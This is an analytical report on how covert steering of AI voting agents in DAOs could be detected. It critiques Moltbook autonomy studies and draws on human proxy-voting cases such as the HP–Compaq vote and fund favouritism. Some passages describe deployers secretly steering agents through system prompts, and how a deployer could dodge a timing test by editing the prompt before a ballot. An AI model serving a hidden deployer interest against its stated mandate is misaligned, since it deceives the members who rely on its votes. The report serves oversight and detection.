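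The study had no list of posts known to be human-prompted, so its main check used an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31, and when it returned on February 3, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that agents with hands-on owners came back first, as one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of human involvement.

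The figures for this check are not consistent. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% that the paper reports for irregular agents elsewhere. The paper also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% between February 3 and 6, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, the opposite of the first conclusion. It gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times it gives are about 68 hours apart.

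A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself makes an agent's timing look irregular. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, for three days before the shutdown and a week after it, would have 60 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68, which gives a coefficient of 1.6. Even a 44-hour gap would give 1.1. Without a correction, the method would class this agent as human-influenced because it was active before and after the shutdown. Many of the agents that posted in the first six hours had presumably been active before, so the 87.7% may partly reflect the shutdown rather than their owners' influence.

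Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's two-week study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, documents the change by comparing archived copies of the platform's instructions to agents. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, for five days at the old interval and five at the new one, would have a coefficient of about 1.2 even without a shutdown.

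### Automated but not independent

*Form Without Function* also applied the coefficient to the 100 most active agents that were still running in early March. Ninety-nine were irregular by its standard (0.7 or above), working in rapid bursts separated by long silences. Yet they were plainly machines. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest agent's was 0.012 seconds. This shows that irregular timing can arise without a human prompting each action. It isn't a replication of the earlier study, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and looked only at very active agents.

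Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, directly criticises the timing method and lists ordinary causes of irregularity: another agent may mention this one, the platform may limit how often it can act, or its owner's laptop may shut down. An agent can also wake up on time and choose not to post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports some of these problems with its own Moltbook agents, which ran on a 20-minute schedule. Sessions had to be restarted by hand after server trouble or platform limits, and each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week instead of the scheduled 504.

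Lewis considers regular timing much stronger evidence, since no person is likely to post exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But it is evidence only of automation, and an automated agent can still follow instructions that serve its owner. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), files written by the owner determine what a Moltbook agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. An owner can edit those files between two heartbeats without changing the timing. Li acknowledges that an owner could also send prompts on a schedule to imitate a heartbeat.

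One of the clearest cases of automated posting in Lewis's data is an agent called eudaemon_0, which posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. That timing rules out a human at the keyboard. But eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about how agents can establish trust in one another, a topic close to its regular job of building a security tool for agents on its owner's behalf.

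Many owners keep adjusting their agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 owners whose agents were selected partly for posting on a regular schedule. Fifty of the owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. In a separate interview, one owner described broadening his agent's focus from affordable food to finance after its replies became repetitive. Fewer than a fifth of the owners contacted gave valid responses, and those who did may adjust their agents more than most. Still, humans clearly do steer some regularly posting agents often.

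The content of the posts didn't support the timing method either. Li scored posts for promotional language, signs that the agent was completing an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. Timing had almost no association with these scores or with features of the owners' accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 in both cases. Li interprets this as showing that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence, but the result would also be expected if timing had little to do with human influence.

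In some groups of near-identical spam posts, every author posted at irregular intervals, which is the best support the posts' content provides. One group consisted of 118 copies of a post offering to trade upvotes. But a spam script that posts in bursts would produce the same pattern.

### Votes have deadlines

The method works poorly for voting because voters cannot choose when ballots open. Suppose an agent always votes exactly one hour after a ballot opens, and five ballots open with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 days between them. The agent's votes have the same gaps, so its coefficient is 1.16 and the method would class it as human-influenced. If the DAO opened a ballot every Thursday instead, almost everyone who voted promptly, human or agent, would look autonomous. Some agents also vote too rarely for any such calculation, and others, such as SKAI, have no published votes.

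A more sensible test would be to measure how long an agent takes to vote after a ballot opens. If it normally takes an hour but takes four days over a contract its deployer is bidding for, somebody should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as a server failure or a very long document. A deployer who knew about the test could avoid it by changing the system prompt before the ballot opened.

Timing is more useful for finding accounts under common control. In Li's initial data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, and when more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. A DAO could look for similar patterns to catch one person voting through many accounts, as Event Horizon suspected was happening in its pool. This wouldn't expose steering by a deployer that openly runs all the agents, since their votes may arrive together even without steering.

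Public records can also mislead readers about who is behind an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But Li reports that the January breach exposed a database in which about 17,000 human accounts operated 1.5 million agents. The two figures cover different groups of agents, and many registered agents never posted. Still, one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

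The breach also revealed that outsiders could post as any agent on the platform, so the agents lacked even independence of custody. Nothing in a post would have shown that an outsider wrote it. In March, *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) still warned that one human might control several agents, and that humans posing as agents might have written some of the content.

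### Single acts and populations

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the conjecture is about single posts, while the main results of the timing study are about thousands of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves expect groups of agents to differ in measurable ways. They ranked agents by signals such as reputation and a verified email address, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The higher-ranked agents received more upvotes per post (2.71 against 1.73) and posted in about twice as many communities. But these signals measure how established an account is, and may have little to do with who directs it. The lower-ranked agents also posted more regularly, so the timing method would tend to class the less established accounts as more autonomous.

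A pattern can be clear across many agents but too weak to help much in judging any one of them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X. Agents resembled their own owners on 37 of 43 measured features of topic, values, mood and style. The correlation was 0.166 for how much they wrote about cryptocurrency and 0.061 for political leaning. With so many pairs, the resemblance is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.166 means that the owners' rankings account for less than 3% of the variation in their agents' rankings, so an outsider can predict very little about an agent's behaviour from its owner's posts.

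The resemblance was about as strong among agents with no public profile text, which suggests explicit configuration was not the main cause. Luo and colleagues could not see the private configuration files, but they think agents probably pick up their owners' habits from everyday use. If so, a voting agent could lean towards its deployer's views even if nobody told it to.

Estimates for a population also need something that the timing study lacked, namely a set of agents whose owners' behaviour is known. Let h be the true share of agents that owners prompt by hand. Suppose the method flags a share s of those agents as human-influenced, and wrongly flags a share f of the agents that run by themselves. The total share flagged is then sh + f(1 − h). Setting this equal to 0.548 gives

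h = (0.548 − f) / (s − f).

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, h is 56%, close to the published figure. If s is still 0.9 but f is 0.5, because shutdowns and bursts make half of the automated agents look irregular, h is only 12%. Nobody has measured s or f, so the share of human-prompted agents on Moltbook is unknown.

The papers also define autonomy differently. An agent that posts every four hours from a prompt telling it to praise its owner's company is autonomous by Li's measure, because nobody disturbs its schedule, but Zerhoudi and colleagues would call its posts human-directed. Their definition is more relevant to voting, since a deployer with an interest in the result can influence the votes through the prompt without triggering each one by hand.

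### Three steered votes in two hundred

A voting record contains many acts by one agent, and an outsider who knows the agent's mandate can compare each vote with it. Suppose an agent votes on 200 items and has a 5% chance of departing from its mandate on each, perhaps because it misreads a document. Without steering, the record would contain about 10 departures. Now suppose the deployer steers three of the votes against the mandate. The other 197 would still include about 10 chance departures, for a total of about 13. An unsteered agent would have 13 or more departures about 20% of the time, so the total is no reason for suspicion.

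Steering is easier to detect if the outsider knows which 10 items the deployer had a stake in, and the three steered votes are among them. An unsteered agent would depart from its mandate by chance on an average of 0.5 of those 10 items, and on three or more only about 1% of the time.

An outsider who knows which result the deployer wanted can detect steering more easily, because steering changes a vote only where the deployer's interest conflicts with the mandate. If the two conflict on five of the 10 items, three or more departures from the mandate among those five would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

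| Items examined | Departures expected by chance | Departures seen | Probability of at least that many without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 13 | 20% |
| The 10 where the deployer has a stake | 0.5 | 3 | 1% |
| The 5 of those where its interest conflicts with the mandate | 0.25 | 3 | 0.1% |

The votes are the same in every row. Outsiders can find the pattern only if they know the deployer's interests, which the deployer may not have disclosed. They also need to list the relevant items before looking at the votes. Someone who tried 20 unrelated lists of 10 items would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one with three or more departures, even if the agent was honest.

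The result depends just as much on the 5% error rate. Agents probably make more mistakes on difficult items, and the items that involve a deployer's money may well be difficult. In the DAO-AI simulation, the agent predicted the outcome of contested proposals far less reliably than that of routine ones. If an honest agent went against its mandate on 20% of the 10 items, it would do so on three or more of them about 32% of the time, and the same record would hardly be suspicious. With a vague mandate, people might not even agree on which votes were departures. If the deployer had written the mandate to suit itself, the agent could serve the deployer's interests without departing from the mandate at all.

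A deployer can also steer the agent less often. If it changes only the most valuable of the 10 votes, the outsider will probably see one departure, but even an honest agent would produce at least one about 40% of the time.

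## How has secret control of human voters come to light?

People who vote on behalf of others can also come under pressure from someone with a stake in the result. One of the best-documented cases is the 2002 shareholder vote on Hewlett-Packard's merger with Compaq, a rival computer maker. Deutsche Bank's asset management arm voted its clients' shares against the merger, then switched the votes to yes on the day of the meeting. Another part of the bank was secretly working for Hewlett-Packard. A lawsuit, a leaked voicemail and a regulator's investigation each revealed part of what happened.

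### Seventeen million votes at Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced the merger in September 2001, and its share price immediately fell 18.7%. HP's shareholders had to approve the deal. Walter Hewlett, a director and the son of one of HP's founders, campaigned against it. The founders' relatives and foundations that joined him held about 18% of the votes.

*In the Matter of Deutsche Asset Management, Inc* (2003), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the firm handled its clients' votes on HP's merger with Compaq. Deutsche Asset Management controlled about 17 million HP shares that belonged to its clients, and a committee called the Proxy Working Group decided how to vote them. In January 2002, HP hired Deutsche Bank's investment bankers to find out how shareholders were likely to vote. It promised them $1 million, plus another $1 million if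 the merger went through. The contract was confidential, so the clients didn't know about it, but two members of the Proxy Working Group learned of the job in February.

On March 15, four days before the shareholders' meeting, the group voted 3 to 1 against the merger. HP found out on March 18, and three of its senior people called their contacts at the bank. Two investment bankers then called the asset manager's chief investment officer and asked that HP be allowed to address the group. The officer asked whether they were applying pressure. They denied it, but said HP was an important client. The officer agreed to a meeting on condition that Hewlett could speak too.

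The group met by telephone the next morning. After Hewlett had spoken and left the call, the investment officer told the members that "we have an enormous banking relationship with Hewlett Packard". The officer asked them to reconsider but said they did not have to change their votes. HP's chief executive, Carly Fiorina, then argued for the merger and closed by calling it "of great importance to our ongoing relationship". An investment banker was also on the call, introduced by name but not by employer. The group voted 4 to 1 in favour, and staff recast all 17 million votes shortly before the polls closed.

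HP won by about 45 million votes, or 51.4% to 48.6%, according to the preliminary count in eWeek's *Judge Clears HP of Misconduct*. Switching 17 million votes from no to yes changes the margin by 34 million, so HP would still have won by about 11 million without the switch. Hewlett's side argued that the bank might have switched as many as 24 million votes, which would have changed the margin by 48 million, enough to decide the result.

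A list of final votes would have shown that the bank supported the merger, but not that the same committee had opposed it four days earlier or that anyone had called in between.

### The lawsuit and the voicemail

Hewlett sued HP nine days after the meeting, claiming that its management had won the bank's votes with inducements and threats. On April 8 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Chandler, 2002, *Hewlett v. Hewlett-Packard Company*). Two days later the San Jose Mercury News published a voicemail that someone had anonymously forwarded to one of its reporters. According to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002), Fiorina had left it for HP's finance chief two nights before the vote. She was worried that Deutsche Bank and another investor, Northern Trust, would reject the merger, and said "we may have to do something extraordinary for those two".

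The message shows that Fiorina was prepared to make an unusual effort, but not what kind. eWeek's *HP Exec Blasts Release of Voice Message* pointed out that it contains no threat to withhold business. Federal prosecutors and the SEC still opened investigations in response to a press report, according to CNN/Money (2002). Deutsche Asset Management replied that its committee had "exercised its independent judgement solely in the interest of its clients". Nobody outside the bank could have checked that statement without learning what the committee members had heard and said.

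The court could examine the call because a Deutsche Bank representative in Germany had taped it, apparently without the knowledge of HP, Hewlett or the bank's American staff. The court first received the tape during the trial. In his April 30 ruling in *Walter Hewlett v. Hewlett Packard*, Chandler (2002) found that HP's presentation and the group's questions were about the merits of the merger, and that the members then debated it without discussing how their vote would affect the bank's business with HP. Because most participants did not know about the recording, Chandler thought it less likely that they had staged the discussion to hide a deal.

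Chandler accepted Fiorina's testimony that she usually ended such calls with a remark like the one about the relationship. The two bankers testified that they had given HP wrong information about how the bank would vote some of its shares, and that they were embarrassed and wanted to give HP a chance to make its case. Chandler was troubled that the bankers had prompted the call and taken part in it, and he doubted that an "ethical wall" separated the bank's two businesses. But he found no credible evidence that they had acted on a threat from HP, and ruled in HP's favour.

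### Why the SEC reached a different result

In August 2003 the SEC censured Deutsche Asset Management and fined it $750,000 over the same vote. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The two decisions are consistent. Hewlett had to prove that the committee switched because HP coerced it, not for independent business reasons. The SEC had to show only that the asset manager had failed to tell its clients about a conflict of interest that a reasonable client would want to know about. Under the law on investment advisers, negligence is enough for a violation, and the SEC does not have to prove that anyone intended or caused harm to the clients. The SEC expressly took no position on whether the committee had done what it believed was best for its clients.

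A conflict of interest is much easier to prove than control. The court needed evidence about why people had changed their minds, while the SEC needed a contract, a few phone calls and the fact that the clients did not know about them.

The trade publication The Middle Market reported that the SEC's case had revealed the confidential fee agreement, and that some experts thought the agreement might have won Hewlett his lawsuit. This seems doubtful. Chandler already knew that HP was the bankers' client. A bonus of $1 million for a successful merger gave the bankers a stronger motive to intervene, but evidence of it would not have shown that they or HP had coerced the committee.

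### When the law allows people to buy votes

Hewlett's claim depended on Delaware's law of vote buying, which goes back to a dispute about the airline Texas International. In 1980 the airline wanted to reorganise through a merger. Its largest shareholder, Jet Capital, could block the plan and intended to, because the merger would have left it with an estimated tax bill of $800,000. Jet Capital dropped its opposition after the airline lent it about $3.3 million on generous terms so that it could avoid the tax.

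In *Schreiber v. Carney*, Judge Hartnett (1982) called this vote buying, which he defined as an agreement in which a shareholder receives a personal benefit, gives up discretion over the vote and "votes as directed by the offeror". Older decisions had condemned all such agreements, partly because they held that shareholders are entitled to rely on one another's independent judgement. Hartnett rejected that reason as obsolete for modern corporations. Vote buying is still illegal if its purpose is to defraud the other shareholders or deprive them of an effective vote. Otherwise, a court can examine whether it was fair. The airline had put the loan to a separate vote, and a majority of the independent shareholders had approved it after full disclosure, so the court had no reason to inquire further.

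In the HP case, Chandler said that shareholders may sell their votes to the highest bidder, but managers may not spend the company's money on votes in a closely fought contest if this undermines the other shareholders' say. He also rejected two defences that would have made hidden deals easy. HP argued that a vote-buying claim required a binding contract, but Chandler held that it was enough if the shareholder had voted as directed in exchange for a personal benefit. HP also argued that promising future business did not use company money, but he replied that HP would have to pay for that business with company money.

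Disclosure can make an arrangement acceptable here too. In a later Delaware case, Portnoy v. Cryo-Cell, the court looked at boards offering seats in return for support. Zeberkiewicz (2008) reads the decision as suggesting that a board can agree to nominate a dissident shareholder without triggering the strictest review, as long as it tells shareholders the details before the election.

The leading court decision on private vote buyers came in 2010, after two factions had fought for control of the company EMAK. A few days before the deadline, the faction led by Donald Kurz, a director, had the support of about 48.4% of the common shares. An ally emailed Kurz that they needed to buy somebody's shares that weekend. Kurz paid a former employee $225,000 for 150,000 shares, or $1.50 each, when the market price was about $0.95. The contract took effect only if the seller handed over his votes.

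Kurz wanted the votes and paid about $82,500 more than the shares' market value. Delaware's Supreme Court still held in *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (Holland, 2010) that this was not improper vote buying. The law firm Potter Anderson's summary, also titled *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*, cites the lack of any evidence of fraud. The court also considered who held the economic interest in the shares. *Delaware Addresses Vote Buying and Synthetic Ownership* (Norwitz and Savitt, 2010) notes that Kurz had bought the future economic interest along with the votes, so he would lose money if he used the votes to damage the company. Kurz's side lost the votes anyway, because the seller's agreement with EMAK did not allow the seller to transfer the shares.

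Delaware law lets someone buy votes to win, but not to cheat the other shareholders. It might not cover a deployer that secretly steers its own AI agent, because vote buying is defined as giving the voter something in return, and the deployer pays nobody. The SEC's case against Deutsche Asset Management is probably a closer parallel, because the firm voted on its clients' behalf without disclosing its own interests.

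### Do fund managers favour their clients?

Conflicts like Deutsche Bank's are common. A mutual fund company that votes on a proposal at, say, Hilton may also be paid to run the pension plan for Hilton's employees, and Hilton's executives choose who gets that contract. Partly because of this conflict, the SEC has required American mutual funds to publish their votes since 2003, and researchers have used the records to look for favouritism.

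Davis and Kim (2007), in *Business ties and proxy voting by mutual funds*, studied the first year of published votes on six kinds of shareholder proposal. Fund families (groups of funds under one manager) with more pension business supported management more often, but they were just as supportive at companies that were not their clients. Davis and Kim suggest that these families knew the public would see their votes and may have adopted lenient voting policies for every company. Ashraf, Jayaraman and Ryan (2012), in *Do Pension-Related Business Ties Influence Mutual Fund Proxy Voting?*, found the same pattern in votes on executive pay.

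This bias would be hard to detect, because a fund family that is equally lenient towards all companies shows no favouritism towards its clients, even if it adopted that policy to please them. An AI agent with a slanted mandate poses the same problem.

In *Ties that Bind*, Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis (2016) found that fund families favoured individual clients when voting. They studied 171,473 votes by the 29 largest fund families on 17,618 proposals at 3,121 companies from 2003 to 2011. They matched these votes with pension plan filings at the Department of Labor, which show who earned fees from each plan. In about 4% of the combinations of family, company and year, the family had received fees from the company's plan, with a median of $220,000.

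Fund families may win business from companies that are well run and deserve support, so simply comparing clients with other companies could mislead. The researchers therefore compared each family's votes at the same company when it had pension business there and when it did not, and compared different families' votes on the same proposal. They controlled for the size of the family's shareholding and a leading proxy adviser's recommendation. They also measured how much more the ties mattered for shareholders' proposals than for management's.

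| Comparison | Effect of business ties on support for management, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All proposals | +2.2 |
| Management's own proposals | −0.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Shareholders' proposals | +3.9 |
| Shareholders' proposals, relative to management's own | about +9 |
| Contested shareholders' proposals, relative to management's own | +12.5 |

The first and third estimates are only weakly significant, while the last two are much more significant. "Contested" means that between 30% and 70% of the votes were in favour. The researchers explain the pattern by saying that applying pressure has downsides for managers, so they use it selectively. Managers can withdraw or soften their own proposals if they expect to lose, but they can't do this with a shareholder's proposal, so they call in favours when they expect a close result.

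The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how much the ties matter. The effect is 2.2 points across all proposals but 12.5 points on contested ones. Fund families supported management on only about 44% of contested proposals, so a shift that large could change some results.

The study still doesn't show which votes the ties changed. Suppose a family with no business ties would support management on 44 of 100 contested proposals, and ties raise the number to 56.5. If the ties never push a vote the other way, they account for 12.5 of those 56.5 votes, or about 22%. Someone who picked one of those votes for management and accused the family of selling it would be wrong almost four times out of five. Each vote also has an innocent explanation, because a family without ties often votes the same way.

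The pattern also does not prove that managers demanded the votes. Business ties predicted later support for management, but support did not predict later ties. This is consistent with pressure, although Cvijanović and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions cannot establish the direction of causation. Calluzzo and Kedia (2018) compared votes over time for a different type of tie. Funds connected to a company backed its management on disputed votes while the connection lasted, but not before it formed or after it ended. This makes it less likely that these funds preferred that management all along.

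### Rented votes and voting blocs in DAOs

In DAOs, people can buy votes without buying the tokens behind them. LobbyFi rents out votes openly, and a buyer used it in an Arbitrum election in 2025. A buyer who rents votes has no lasting stake in the organisation, unlike Kurz, who bought shares. An open market lets members see that somebody has paid for votes, although they may know the buyer only as an account.

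Researchers have also studied vote buying that leaves no public trace. If the seller votes from the usual account and is paid elsewhere, the blockchain shows an ordinary vote. The voting record alone cannot reveal that the vote was bought, just as it cannot reveal that an AI agent was steered.

A different approach is to ignore the reasons and measure how many voters in effect act as one. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, point out that counting accounts can make a DAO look more decentralised than it is. One person with 51% of the tokens can spread them over many accounts, and separate people may vote together because of bribes, shared interests or the wish to agree with someone influential. Their measure first groups voters who gain and lose from the same outcomes into blocs. It then calculates the entropy of the blocs' shares of the voting power, a number that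 is higher when power is more evenly spread. With a common definition of entropy, and p₁, p₂ and so on as the blocs' shares, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose ten accounts each hold 10% of the votes. If they are all independent, the entropy H is log₂ 10, or 3.32. If six of them always want the same outcome, they form one bloc with 60% of the votes, the other four still have 10% each, and H falls to 1.77, the entropy of about 3.4 equal voters. That number is a little misleading, because the bloc of six can win every vote that needs a simple majority. The framework allows other definitions of entropy, including ones that depend only on the largest bloc.

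Nobody can directly observe what each voter stands to gain, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate the blocs from public data such as past votes. This can show that a group of accounts votes together, but not why. A bloc of AI agents, for example, might vote together because someone is steering them, because they share a model, or because their users agree. The measure is most useful for finding groups to investigate and for estimating how much damage a hidden controller could do.

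Fábrega and colleagues prove, within their model, that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised, so low entropy is not the only warning sign. Bribery then makes the DAO less decentralised by aligning the sellers with the buyer. A DAO that spreads its votes among many small holders may therefore become a better target for a vote buyer.

### Witnesses, records and known conflicts

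Anyone who pressures a human voter has to tell someone what they want, and that person may talk. In the HP case, somebody forwarded a voicemail, a colleague taped a call, and executives and bankers had to testify. The leak attracted investigators, but a court and a regulator had to use their legal powers to obtain the recording, the emails and the fee agreement. A deployer who edits an AI agent's system prompt needs no accomplice. The edit may leave a record in the deployer's files, which a court could demand if the deployer has kept them and somebody has grounds to sue.

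Cvijanović and colleagues used statistics to detect favouritism among fund managers, without a leak or a lawsuit. They could do this only because the law required funds to publish their votes and pension plans to report whom they paid. Without the pension filings, they could not have told which companies in their data on more than 170,000 votes were clients.

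## How much do proxy advisers sway votes, and how is that measured?

Fund families often vote alike because they buy the same advice. Two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according to the US Justice Department. Researchers have tried for over twenty years to work out how many votes these firms change. This is difficult because a fund that agrees with ISS may have reached the same view by itself. The best-known estimate, that ISS shifts votes on executive pay by about 25 percentage points, relies on a quirk in ISS's procedures. Researchers could use a similar quirk to measure how much an AI agent's votes depend on the way its deployer set it up.

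### From a recommendation to a ballot

An investor with shares in thousands of companies receives far more ballots than its staff can study. A proxy adviser's analysts read each company's filings before the shareholder meeting, apply a written policy and recommend a vote on every item. Clients can accept the adviser's policy or have the adviser apply their own.

Advisers also handle the voting. Software on the adviser's platform fills in the client's ballot according to the chosen policy and submits it, unless someone at the client notices a reason to change it and does so before the deadline. This is automatic voting, which critics call robovoting.

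Daly (2026), the head of the SEC's investment management division, says in a speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that the agency encouraged the practice. In a 2003 rule, the SEC told fund managers to vote in their clients' best interest, and most concluded that they had to vote on everything. SEC staff indicated in letters, which the agency has since withdrawn, that a manager could avoid a conflict of interest by handing the vote to a proxy adviser. That would have suited a firm in Deutsche Asset Management's position. Many managers then also handed over ordinary votes where they had no conflict.

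### Agreement and influence

Say-on-pay votes, which are non-binding shareholder votes on executive pay, became mandatory at many American companies in 2011. In a letter to the SEC that attached their 2016 paper, *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2018) examined 2,020 of these votes from 2010 and 2011. Average support was 93.2% when ISS recommended voting for the pay plan and 68.9% when it recommended voting against. Shareholders approved all 1,764 plans that ISS backed and rejected 29 of the 256 it opposed.

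The gap of about 24 points does not measure how many votes ISS changed, because shareholders may object to a proposal for the same reasons ISS does. If a chief executive gets a large raise after a terrible year, for example, support would fall even without a recommendation from ISS. ISS made this argument in 2012 when it opposed tighter regulation, writing that its clients share its general approach to corporate governance and that a correlation between its advice and their votes "does not prove causality".

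Comparing different kinds of shareholder doesn't settle how much proxy advisers sway votes. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a study in which opposition from ISS was associated with a 51-point difference in support among institutional investors, but only 2 points among individuals. The gap may reflect ISS's influence, since institutions buy its research and individuals mostly don't. But institutions are also more likely to have read about the raise, and could have opposed it without ISS's advice.

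### The cut-off

To separate influence from agreement, researchers need something that changes the advice without changing the quality of the proposal. Malenko and Shen used the rule by which ISS screened pay plans in 2010 and 2011. ISS first checked a company's total shareholder return (the change in its share price plus dividends) over one year and over three years. If both were below the median for the company's industry, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Otherwise it was likely to recommend a yes vote without much analysis.

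A company slightly below the median is hardly different from one slightly above it. The medians depended on the returns of every large company in the industry on a particular day, so no company could easily arrange to be above its median. ISS treated companies on either side of the median differently, but shareholders would otherwise have no obvious reason to do so.

The calculation has three steps. Malenko and Shen first compared the recommendations on either side of the cut-off. On their graph, the share of companies with a negative recommendation was about 20 percentage points higher just below it. They then compared the votes, and average support was about 5 points lower just below it. The last step is to divide one by the other. Out of 100 companies just below the cut-off, about 20 got a negative recommendation because of the closer scrutiny. If those 20 account for the whole 5-point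 drop in the average, each must have lost

5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points.

In their main regressions, which used the 403 votes within 5 points of the cut-off, the estimated share of negative recommendations jumped 15 points, from 10% to 25%. The estimated effect on support was again about 25 points.

The method fails if shareholders were using the same cut-off themselves, or if pay plans differed on either side of it. Malenko and Shen checked for both. Support no longer jumped at the cut-off in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, and it did not jump in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Chief executives' pay was similar on both sides.

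A fall of 25 points rarely defeats a pay plan. It would take a company from the average of 93% support to about 68%. But under ISS's guidelines, if a plan gets less than 70% and the board does not respond adequately, ISS may recommend voting against board members the next time.

The estimate is well known but imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level, but the paper's wording implies that it is not significant at the 1% level. If so, its 95% confidence interval starts between 0 and 6 points and ends between 44 and 50.

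### Why other estimates are lower

Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, concluded that popular accounts greatly exaggerate ISS's power. They studied uncontested director elections, in which nobody runs against the company's candidates. After accounting for the features of companies and candidates that investors care about, they estimated that an ISS recommendation moves 6% to 10% of the votes.

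According to Malenko and Shen, this estimate assumes that individual investors vote exactly as institutions would if ISS did not exist. That is a strong assumption, because people who own only a few shares may not vote at all. For votes on pay, *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2013) gives a range, which Malenko and Shen report as 5.7 to 25 points. The low end assumes that every institution with a large stake ignores ISS, and that all shareholders who do their own research reach the same conclusions on average. The high end assumes that ISS's influence explains the whole correlation between its recommendations and the votes.

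| Study | Votes | Estimated effect of a negative recommendation | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Uncontested director elections | 6 to 10 points | Individuals vote as institutions would without ISS |
| Ertimur and colleagues | Executive pay | 5.7 to 25 points | How many large investors do their own research |
| Malenko and Shen | Executive pay, near the cut-off | 25 points | Companies on either side of the cut-off are alike |

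The studies seem to disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how investors would have voted without advice. The difference between votes on directors and votes on pay seems to matter less, because Malenko and Shen mention a study by Bach and Metzger that also found an effect of 25 points for directors. That study used a different outside event, the passing of a shareholder proposal, which can lead ISS to oppose directors. The two methods that avoid guessing how investors would have voted both give 25 points, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth for the years around 2011, although the cut-off result alone could not rule out 6.

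The average also hides large differences between investors. Malenko and Shen found a stronger effect at companies with many institutional shareholders who hold small stakes or trade often. An investor with 0.01% of a company gains almost nothing from studying its pay plan, and may well vote automatically. The overall effect would be 25 percentage points if a quarter of the votes belonged to investors who always follow ISS and everyone else ignored it, or if every investor followed ISS a quarter of the time. Researchers need the votes of individual funds to tell these two cases apart, because the voting totals would be the same.

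### Who is following whom?

Influence also runs from clients to advisers. Choi and colleagues describe ISS largely as an information agent that collects facts its subscribers already consider important. A fund that dislikes directors who miss meetings can follow ISS instead of counting absences itself. ISS also surveys investors about its policies. In one survey, 72% said a board should respond when more than 30% of shareholders oppose its pay plan, which matches ISS's threshold of 70% support.

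The cut-off method and the simple comparison of votes both gave an effect of about 25 points. If advice only repeated what investors would have concluded anyway, the cut-off method should have found a much smaller effect. Malenko and Shen infer that ISS's recommendations have little to do with what well-informed shareholders find out for themselves, perhaps because ISS applies one standard to every company. Ertimur and colleagues disagree about the single standard, because they found that advisers opposed pay plans more often where performance was poor and pay was high. The match between the two estimates is weak evidence for either view because the margin of error is so wide.

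Companies respond to advice before anyone votes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that a significant number of companies changed their pay plans ahead of the vote to include features that advisers were known to favour. Share prices fell slightly on average when they did, which suggests that investors thought the changes harmful. Studies of voting miss this influence because the company gets a positive recommendation and the plan passes easily. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* reports that companies whose support on pay fell just below the level that triggers an ISS review began to talk to their shareholders more, and shareholders seemed to value it.

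A widely used AI voting agent would probably have similar effects. People who want money from a DAO would learn which proposals the agent tends to support and write theirs to match. The agent's voting record would then look uncontroversial even if its deployer had slanted the mandate.

### Selling advice to both sides

ISS sells consulting to companies and also advises their shareholders on how to vote. A company might buy the consulting in the hope of a better recommendation, and ISS might hesitate to upset a customer. Fund families have a similar conflict of interest when they vote at companies whose pension plans they run. Researchers could look for favouritism by ISS in the same way if they knew which companies pay it and when they started paying.

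Proxy advisers say they make few material errors and that most complaints from companies are "differences of opinion", according to *Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Companies do have a motive to call an unwelcome recommendation a mistake. Some institutional investors also say they could not vote at hundreds of companies without the advisers' help.

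Another defence of proxy advisers is that investors could stop buying their advice if it were bad or biased. Malenko and Malenko's *Proxy Advisory Firms* quotes a US government report's summary of this argument, that institutional investors "are free to choose whether and how to employ proxy advisory firms". The argument works for investors who check the advice. But a fund that buys advice mainly to satisfy a duty to vote has little reason to check it, and ISS seems to have the most influence over such investors.

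### New rules in 2025 and 2026

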